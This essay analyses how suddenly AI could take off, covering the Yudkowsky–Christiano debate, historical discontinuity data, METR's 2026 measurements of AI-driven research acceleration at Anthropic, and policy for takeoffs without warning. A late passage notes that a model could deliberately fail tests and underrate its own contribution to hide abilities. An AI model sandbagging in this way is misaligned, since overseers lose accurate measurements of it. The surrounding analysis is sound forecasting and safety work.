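Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. A few genetic changes to a chimpanzee-like animal produced one that could eventually build nuclear reactors, so he infers that some small changes to a mind's design greatly increase what it can do.

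To support his argument, Alexander notes that chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase produced a cleverer animal, but only the second led to mathematics and guns.

Christiano answers that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and bred, not ones that were useful, and being able to do science didn't help them do either. Simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could therefore lie unused for millions of years. AI companies constantly select for usefulness, and if one saw a simple way to make its product ten times better, it would do so at once. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a manufacturer that forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because nobody had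 been trying to sell anything.

This explains the jump without requiring AI to jump too. Yudkowsky objects that it replaces evidence with a guess. We know that a brain can be put together in a way that generalises suddenly, but nobody has shown that a mind could double the world economy without also being able to build a better AI. He accepts that aiming for generality should change the shape of the curve, but he doesn't think it follows that the curve will be smooth.

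A reader of the essay asked Christiano about the harder case of John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as anyone else's but who was far better than most people at science. Christiano said his answer still applied, though less strongly, because natural selection came closer to favouring technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. If small differences between brains separate an ordinary person from von Neumann, an AI might cross the human range quickly even after companies have spent years making it as useful as they can.

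The comparison is consistent with a weaker version of Christiano's claim, that intermediate forms existed. Alexander notes that about seven million years of them separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. On the same Cambrian scale, which he calls a very forced comparison, that is about one year of AI history. A year is too short for the output-doubling test, but long enough for someone inside a laboratory to notice something.

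### The historical record

Both men also argued from the history of inventions, and Alexander complained that there are so many inventions that anyone can find examples for either side. Counting them is more useful, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most careful attempt to do so.

The researchers deliberately looked for jumps. They gathered candidates from their own knowledge, searches and other people's suggestions. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. For each candidate, they chose something measurable, such as the length of the longest bridge, and collected the historical records.

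The researchers measured a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it skipped. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend had been clear enough for the new point to count as a real break from it.

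Of the 38 trends examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. Many of these jumps depended on poor data. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), an update by one of the researchers that counts 37 trends, adds five events with robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Grace expected people to find errors in the details, but wrote that she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

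Nuclear weapons are the best-known large jump. The first ones raised the energy an explosive releases for its weight by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the pre-1945 rate. They did not clearly improve energy per dollar, although the evidence on cost is weak. The jump also came after years of work, because the project first had to produce enough uranium and plutonium. The people doing that work had plenty of warning, but it was secret, so everyone else had almost none.

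As a base rate, these results favour Christiano. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or about a 1% chance of one in any given decade. Because the sample was chosen for jumps, AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, but leaves the question open.

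The kind of measure mattered too. Eleven of the sixteen trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had a large jump. There were no large jumps in the six trends that tracked something closer to what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Christiano would expect this, because people work hardest on what they really want, but six trends is a very small sample. The two AI cases were also smooth. The best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition had no such jump either when AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom, won its competition in 2012, although the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

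But the study measures jumps in years of progress, which makes it a poor guide to what would count as sudden in AI, where a year brings much larger gains than it does in bridges. If software becomes three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a ten-year jump is a gain of about 59,000 times. An overnight gain of 27 times would frighten most people in the field, but AI Impacts would record it as a three-year jump, too small to list.

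The study also looks for points above a trend, whereas a takeoff driven by feedback would make the trend steeper. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which gets steeper over time. AI following a fast enough hyperbola could pass human level in weeks without this method counting a jump. The record also provides very little evidence about technologies that can do research on their successors, because ships, bridges and bombs cannot.

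### Whether belief in a sudden takeoff predicts anything

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the 2021 chat trying to find something to bet on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised gradualists, yet wouldn't say beforehand what he expected himself. Christiano expected AI coding tools to start out nearly useless and then improve steadily. He guessed that the value of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a huge leap within two.

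According to Alexander, Christiano thought everything would grow at a steady rate, and Yudkowsky thought it would do so until we suddenly died. It is difficult to tell in advance who is right because the world would look the same under either view until the last day.

They also disagreed about what to measure. After the debate was published, the commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a program predicts text. Gwern, another commenter, replied that nobody could have told from the trend at which score the models would become useful. Yudkowsky agreed, and asked what it means to expect gradual progress if the smooth measures have no known relation to the abilities people care about. Christiano offered to make predictions about money, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky liked, and wanted him to name another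 measure if none of those was right. Yudkowsky is right that a smooth trend can hide a threshold, but Christiano's offer was fair, because it is hard to learn anything from a view if the people who hold it can't name any measure on which they expect a surprise.

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one bet, on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, using an agreed definition of winning. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Alexander suggested that people should move slightly towards Yudkowsky's view if it happened. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 competition, so Yudkowsky deserves some credit, though fast progress in mathematics isn't the same as a sudden takeoff.

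Christiano later had a more precise version of the argument with Byrnes, around the time when he guessed that revenue from large, general deep learning systems would reach about $1 billion in 2023. He argued that if takeoff is slow, AI has to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff is fast, earnings could stop rising anywhere below that, and he suggested treating every tenfold step between $10 million and $10 trillion as equally likely to be the last. That range contains six such steps. Each one that AI passes rules out some of the worlds in which takeoff is fast and none of the worlds in which it is slow:

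| Yearly revenue reached | Share of the range still possible | Evidence for slow over fast takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | all | none |
| $1 billion | two thirds | 1.5 to 1 |
| $100 billion | one third | 3 to 1 |

Someone who started with Christiano's one-in-three probability of a fast takeoff would lower it to 25% once revenue reached $1 billion, and to about 14% at $100 billion.

Byrnes objected that he had never made that prediction. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to work out the half-life of tritium. He thought it would be silly to treat that law as predicting every half-life equally and then penalize it when the actual one is measured. His belief in a sudden takeoff concerns a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and it doesn't imply anything about how much money language models will make. He added that it was always obvious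 that ordinary AI could earn more than $1 billion a year, because translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry.

Christiano replied that Byrnes had to take some position on how far language models would go. If they transformed the world first, the takeoff would be slow, whatever the later kind of AI did. So anyone who expects a sudden takeoff must also expect today's AI to level off before it transforms the world, and has to say roughly where. Christiano asked what principle would allow today's AI to be worth $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion.

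Christiano's logic is right, but so is Byrnes's objection that the numbers in the table don't reflect his views. If Byrnes had always expected today's AI to level off at about the importance of the internet, $100 billion in revenue should hardly change his mind. That revenue is evidence against people who expected AI to stay economically unimportant, and against anyone who refused to make a prediction. Revenue of several trillion dollars would be evidence against Byrnes, but by then there might be little time left to act on it.

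### What investment and revenue have changed

In 2021, Yudkowsky made a claim that later events could count against. Christiano had described a world in which investors had put trillions of dollars into AI and its yearly revenue was probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, mainly because he expected regulation to stop AI from earning so much. He still thought AI companions could become a $100 billion industry within ten years, and that coding tools could get much better.

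Spending and revenue have since moved a long way towards what Christiano described. The largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other capital projects. Press reports from late 2026, based partly on unnamed sources, imply that OpenAI and Anthropic together have more than $100 billion a year in revenue, which is still well short of trillions. But coding assistants went from poor to slightly less poor to very useful, in about the order Christiano described, and they began to speed up AI development well before any takeoff.

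How much should this change anyone's mind? A commenter who replied to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* in 2025 put it at roughly 2 to 1 in favour of a slower takeoff. In the commenter's view, the sudden-takeoff story makes almost no prediction about early investment, while the gradual one predicts a great deal of it. An update of that size has these effects:

| Confidence in a sudden takeoff before | Confidence after |
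| --- | --- |
| 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% |

The commenter acknowledged that it won't convince anyone who was already sure. That seems about right, since investors might have put a lot of money into language models even if a quite different kind of AI were going to take off later.

The same commenter gave about a 3% chance to the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 high-end AI chips builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group does. The commenter thought smaller surprises were more likely, giving about a 10% chance to a sudden leap worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance to such a leap at some point before AI is wildly superhuman. The commenter also thought it plausible, though unlikely, that each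 increase in computing power would start to produce much larger gains in ability at around human level. AI might then cross the human range in months, or perhaps weeks. So someone can think the years since 2021 have favoured Christiano and still take a fairly sudden takeoff seriously.

Christiano's test may fail even if his argument is right. AI has become useful gradually, but world output is not growing at anything like the 19% a year needed to double in four years. Even if a four-year doubling began at the start of 2027, it would not finish until the end of 2030. Anyone who expects AI to make world output double in a single year before then should expect the test to fail, even if every new model is only slightly better than the last.

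## Signs that can be measured, and what they show

World output may react too late to be a useful warning, so earlier warning has to come from tests of AI systems and from the laboratories that build them. By November 2026, several measurements of this kind had given mixed results. AI still did badly on a lot of real research, but progress at one leading laboratory appeared to have almost doubled in speed.

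### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate falls to 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives values of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

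For the next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of them. Even for Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so values for later models can't show whether progress has sped up.

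In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. At 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon was only about four hours. Reliability matters a lot for a loop that runs without people. If an AI has to complete ten tasks in a row and succeeds at each half the time, it completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. With an 80% success rate on each task, it completes all ten about 11% of the time, and with 99%, about 90%. But if a computer can check each step, the AI can retry the ones that fail, so low reliability costs money but doesn't stop the work.

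The tasks are also unlike most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR itself acknowledges: a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also criticises the small and unrepresentative group of people who supplied the human times, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will transform the economy. That conclusion is too strong when applied to warning signs, because an unrealistic benchmark can still show a change in the speed of progress, as long as the distortion stays about the same from one model to the next.

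### How AI does on real research

OpenAI and Google have published figures on the tasks their staff give to AI. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

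Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If we allow for the full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates are still three or four times too long. Even the unadjusted 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months.

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that is right, it is good evidence against a takeoff in the next few months. But researchers choose which tasks to give a model, and they may give a better model harder work. The success rate on 16-minute tasks could then stay flat even if the model improved a lot.

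OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the less well-defined task of answering the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and authors may judge other answers to their own questions strictly. Still, the outcome fits the weakness in research judgment that Anthropic had described a month earlier.

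METR has also tried to measure AI's research ability in terms of money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. METR tested this metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

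METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an entry from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

This measures what a takeoff needs more closely than task length does, because it includes the cost of experiments and failed ideas. The estimated cost for humans is very uncertain, though, because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. The starting entry was also highly optimised, so the result may not apply well to research areas where easy gains remain. If METR repeated the test on every new model, the results would be more useful than any single figure.

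### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Its index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so if a newer model rates more generously, the index could rise without any change in the research.

Two readings are also too few to show the shape of the curve. A straight line through them reaches about 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches at least 92%. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi quotes this forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as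 consistent with other methods.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work wouldn't show how much faster the work goes, because the tasks left to people may still limit the pace. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that more AI participation doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process in which each improvement helps produce the next.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if everything apart from coding were a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding could raise the amount of code only up to a ceiling. A reader put that ceiling at double for researchers who used to spend half their time on other work. If the amount of code rises far beyond the ceiling, people are probably using the extra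 code for things that weren't worth the effort before, such as testing less promising ideas. The amount of code can therefore increase much more than research progress does.

Staff surveys give the most dramatic numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model in October said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain in the company's. In May, METR had made similar objections to an earlier Anthropic survey, which also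 had too few respondents.

If the twelvefold gain were real and had doubled the pace of progress, each doubling of productivity would have made progress only about 21% faster. Either the employees greatly overestimated their gains or something other than their productivity was limiting the research.

### Whether progress has sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks the best AI models across the industry, and its top score has risen steadily by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. Naam reports that five points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. A straight line on this index therefore means very fast progress, but not acceleration.

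In September 2026, public claims went well beyond these measurements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of drastically faster progress. More than 20 researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, warned in a paper that the pace of development could become uncontrollable. The paper included tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such extrapolations assume that trends continue, so they can't confirm that the trends have changed. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two and was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had come from factors other than AI.

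On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the claims much better support. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which METR measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's own figures may have understated its earlier models' performance, or that other developers may tune their models more closely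 to benchmarks, either of which could explain the difference (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from three models that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi observes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that the pace changed just once, with a jump at Mythos. Anthropic had estimated accelerations of at least 1.5 in its documents for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in those for Haiku 5.5, and the newest internal models brought the estimate to 1.9. The fact that these models are unreleased helps explain how Epoch's index could look steady while progress inside Anthropic was speeding up. The index also follows the leading model from any company, so a company that is catching up can improve unusually fast without moving it.

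METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress in October would still have been about 1.2 times the old rate if AI hadn't contributed. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, can't explain why it has lasted.

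Naam is less convinced. He attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on researchers, data and experiments. The baseline is another weakness, because an ordinary year would look like acceleration if progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. Finally, the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may improve faster at these than at research.

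METR makes a decent case that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but its public case that AI is the main cause is weaker. The finding surprised well-informed people. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A pace that has doubled may not keep rising. Suppose an index used to gain 15 points a year and has just gained 28.5, or 1.9 times as many. The rate may have jumped to 28.5 at the start of the year and stayed there, or it may have climbed steadily from 15 to 42 points a year, which gives the same total. If the pattern continues, the index will gain another 28.5 points next year in the first case and 55.5 in the second. With a handful of models and noisy scores, it is very hard to tell which is happening.

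METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### How to recognise feedback

A self-sustaining loop may be almost undetectable when it begins, just after Burtsev's number passes 1. With his illustrative starting values, a number of 1.1 makes a small lead grow by about 0.8% a year, so the lead would take 87 years to double. No benchmark could distinguish that growth from the ordinary variation between models. The lead would grow faster as research sped up or the feedback got stronger.

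Burtsev therefore recommends measuring the parts of the loop directly:

| Quantity | What someone would have to find out | Related public evidence in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback strength | How much more research gets done because the AI is better | Staff polls and METR's rough figure of 80% |
| Carry-over to successors | How much of that benefit reaches the next model | Claude's share of merged code, and reports of a review bottleneck |
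| Cycle length | How long an improvement takes to help with further research | Completion dates for three of Anthropic's unreleased models |
| Rising difficulty | How much more research the next equal gain takes | One estimate of the human work behind each 1% gain on the speedrun |

Feedback strength is the most important of these and the least certain. Researchers at METR say the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in the loop. A laboratory could get a much better estimate by giving a new model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others, then comparing what the teams contributed to the next model. This would be expensive, and the teams could not share results in the meantime, but it would separate the effect of AI from that of hiring and spending.

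The share of research that AI leads reflects its autonomy, and is a poor substitute for measuring carry-over, the share of its improvements that reach the next model. An AI can run experiments all night without supervision and still contribute nothing to its successor if the results fail their checks or nobody builds them into the next training run. It can contribute more while needing a lot of human help if people review its ideas quickly and use the good ones.

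The clues about cycle length are more worrying. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October, so a new one arrived every month or two. If each model had helped substantially with the next, the loop could already be repeating several times a year. But the true cycle could be considerably longer, because a laboratory can train several models at once and may start planning a later one before an earlier one is ready to help.

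To measure rising difficulty, someone would have to record the effort behind equal gains over many years. The speedrun could provide such a record on a small scale, since volunteers have already documented 82 improvements to it, but the results might not apply to much larger models.

Burtsev thinks that measurements like these might reveal a change before the most visible phase of acceleration. The sign would be that each gain in AI's research ability produces a bigger next gain. Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could measure and share without much difficulty. There is little research on the subject outside the companies. Chen and colleagues surveyed the literature on self-improvement and found that its most neglected area was measurement good enough to guide governance.

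### Who can see the signs

Even people who work at the laboratories, who are best placed to notice an acceleration, can notice it late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the documents that Anthropic filed before its stock market launch. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that it had already been late to identify one.

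The delay comes partly from the measurements. A benchmark score comes after the model it measures, and the research behind that model happened earlier still. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Forecasts can give earlier warning than benchmarks, but outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen.

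METR had much more information than the public, including scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal analyses and about 15 interviews. It didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and in a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks.

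Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster too. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible and contrasts it with OpenAI's more detailed figures.

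McCandlish's argument is reasonable for technical methods but weaker for a summary number, since knowing how much faster research is going would help competitors very little in copying it. The number can also matter a great deal to outsiders. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the doubling threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The public version of the August report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while the private version's figures implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. These are consistent, but someone who read only the public version would have had little idea how close the company was to the threshold.

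This is a real precursor, but the public learned about it months later, and only because Anthropic had invited METR to investigate. No comparable investigation covered OpenAI or Google, and their published figures on real tasks don't measure whether AI has sped up their overall progress.

### Takeoffs that the measurements would miss

The Epoch index gives higher scores for broad ability, so it could understate an AI that was exceptional at AI research but mediocre at most other things. Research benchmarks could overstate broader progress, because AI might get much better at them without improving on wider, economically valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities for this reason. The expenditure horizon is better suited to narrow systems, but so far METR has applied it to only one small training problem.

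The kind of feedback loop Burtsev describes, which sustains itself only through exchanges between companies, could also go unnoticed. Detecting one would require data on how quickly each company benefits from the others' discoveries, and an assessment of Anthropic alone can't provide that data.

Nearly all of these tests are reliable only if the AI does its best. A model that deliberately failed long tasks would shorten its measured time horizon, lower its benchmark scores and appear worse at research than it is. The problem is worse when AI also supplies the ratings, as it does for Anthropic's index of AI-led research, because the same system could hide an ability and then underrate its own contribution.

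Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would probably not appear in the data. He expects it to look like a toy until late in its development, so there would be little reason to test it. A steady Epoch index is therefore almost no evidence about whether somebody is close to discovering such an algorithm.

The hardest problem is that a takeoff could be too fast to measure. Even with about a year of scores after the change in October 2025, METR's confidence interval for the acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A two-week takeoff might begin and end between one model's test results and the next.

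## What a takeoff without warning implies for research and policy

Waiting to deal with the risk of a fast takeoff until it looks close works only if a sign appears, people recognise it, and enough time remains to finish preparing. Many preparations, such as passing a law or training a generation of safety researchers, take years, so a sign six months ahead would come too late for them.

### The odds of waiting

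Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that a fast takeoff would give a sign that people recognise, and a 40% chance that a recognised sign would come early enough. Waiting for a sign would then succeed only 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4), even though neither assumption is especially pessimistic.

Starting now has the opposite problem, because people pay for it even if no takeoff comes. To compare the two, let *q* be the chance of a fast takeoff, *L* the loss that preparation would prevent, and *c* the cost of preparing. Assume for simplicity that preparation works if finished in time, that people who start now will finish in time, and that there are no false alarms.

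- Starting now costs *c* and prevents an expected loss of *qL*.
- Waiting costs 0.7*qc* on average, because people pay only if they see a sign, and prevents an expected loss of 0.28*qL*.

Starting now is better if the extra loss it prevents, 0.72*qL*, is greater than its extra cost, (1 − 0.7*q*)*c*:

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Starting now is better if the loss is more than |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 13 times the cost |
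| 1% | 138 times the cost |
| 0.1% | about 1,400 times the cost |

If the loss is human extinction, a cheap precaution easily meets even the condition in the last row. But the table overstates the case for early work, which may prove useless because nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like. If preparation done now is only half as likely to work as preparation done after a warning sign, the figure in the first row rises from 13 to 42. If it is less than 28% as likely to work, waiting is better however much is at stake.

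People can also do part of the work now and the rest later. Suppose that full preparation takes two years, and that each extra month of work lowers the chance of having enough time by the same proportion. If people do three quarters of the work in advance, the remaining six months of work will fit into the lead time about 80% of the time instead of 40%, which doubles the chance of success from 28% to 56%. This is a good argument for drafting emergency laws and training inspectors before anyone knows whether they will be necessary. The argument fails only if no sign appears, because the 70% then becomes zero.

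### Smoke without an alarm

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that nobody should expect a universally accepted sign that AGI is coming. His argument matters even more for a takeoff that might follow within days of AGI.

He starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% did. Five out of eight groups of three ordinary students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had decided independently, with the same 75% chance of reacting, at least one would have reacted in 98% of the groups.

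The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm while checking how the others react, and everyone sees only calm people. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky expects AI to give many signs of what is coming but no clear alarm. People will always be able to dispute what an impressive result means, as they did when computers beat the best players at chess and Go. Even inventors can be badly wrong about their own work. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he started one. When people don't know how to build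 something, it feels much the same to them whether someone else will build it in two years or in fifty.

Better forecasters might not help. If a takeoff's hazard rate is constant, a perfect forecaster would give the same forecast the day before the takeoff as ten years earlier. Similarly, if someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 immediately before the 1 comes up.

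Actual forecasts are much worse than that. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Yudkowsky cites, the answers implied a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. For researchers asked about every occupation instead, the figure was 121 years. A reader pointed out that the order of the questions may explain some of the gap, because the second group first had to give dates for several particular jobs and may have felt obliged to give a later date for "all jobs".

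Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. He asks them to imagine that everyone else shares their probability estimate and agrees that it justifies acting. If they would then act, a lack of evidence about AI isn't what is stopping them. He adds that people who put off the work this year usually put it off next year too.

Events since 2017 count partly against him. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Less than a week later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. So prominent people did speak up while others still denied that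 AGI existed. But they hadn't agreed on what to do, and ETV Bharat reports that Amodei made his appeal while METR was still examining how much Anthropic had sped up.

A better reply to Yudkowsky is that people can build an alarm. Most of us leave a building when a fire alarm rings partly because we have practised since childhood. Governments and companies could choose a measurement, agree in advance on what they will do when it reaches a certain value, and rehearse. It wouldn't matter much if the value were somewhat arbitrary, since its purpose would be to make everyone act at once. Yudkowsky doesn't show that such an agreement is impossible, though he gives good reasons to doubt that it will happen.

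### Research aimed at the sudden case

Even if nobody can tell which kind of takeoff is coming, researchers have to decide which kind to prepare for. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, begin by arguing that a slow takeoff is safer, for three reasons. Safety researchers would know much more about the systems they were trying to make safe, which could make their work several times as valuable. The public would see the danger, so the amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. And several groups would probably have advanced AI at the same time, so the outcome would depend less on any one system behaving well.

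They draw two conclusions that seem at first to conflict:

1. When people can influence the speed of takeoff, they should generally push for a slow one.
2. Safety researchers should generally work on the problems of a fast one.

The second follows from how little safety work would otherwise be done before a fast takeoff. Suppose that each doubling of safety work raises the chance of a good outcome by the same amount, and that a slow takeoff would attract 100 times as much work as a fast one. One extra project today is then worth 100 times as much if the takeoff is fast. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff has only a 10% chance would give the fast case a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and the slow case a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The fast case would therefore get about eleven times as much weight.

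This assumes that safety work helps as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, but the most sudden takeoffs may be the hardest to influence. If an AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent overnight, safety work will help only if people had already built its results into that particular system. In the example above, the advantage disappears if each doubling of work does less than 9% as much good in a fast takeoff as in a slow one.

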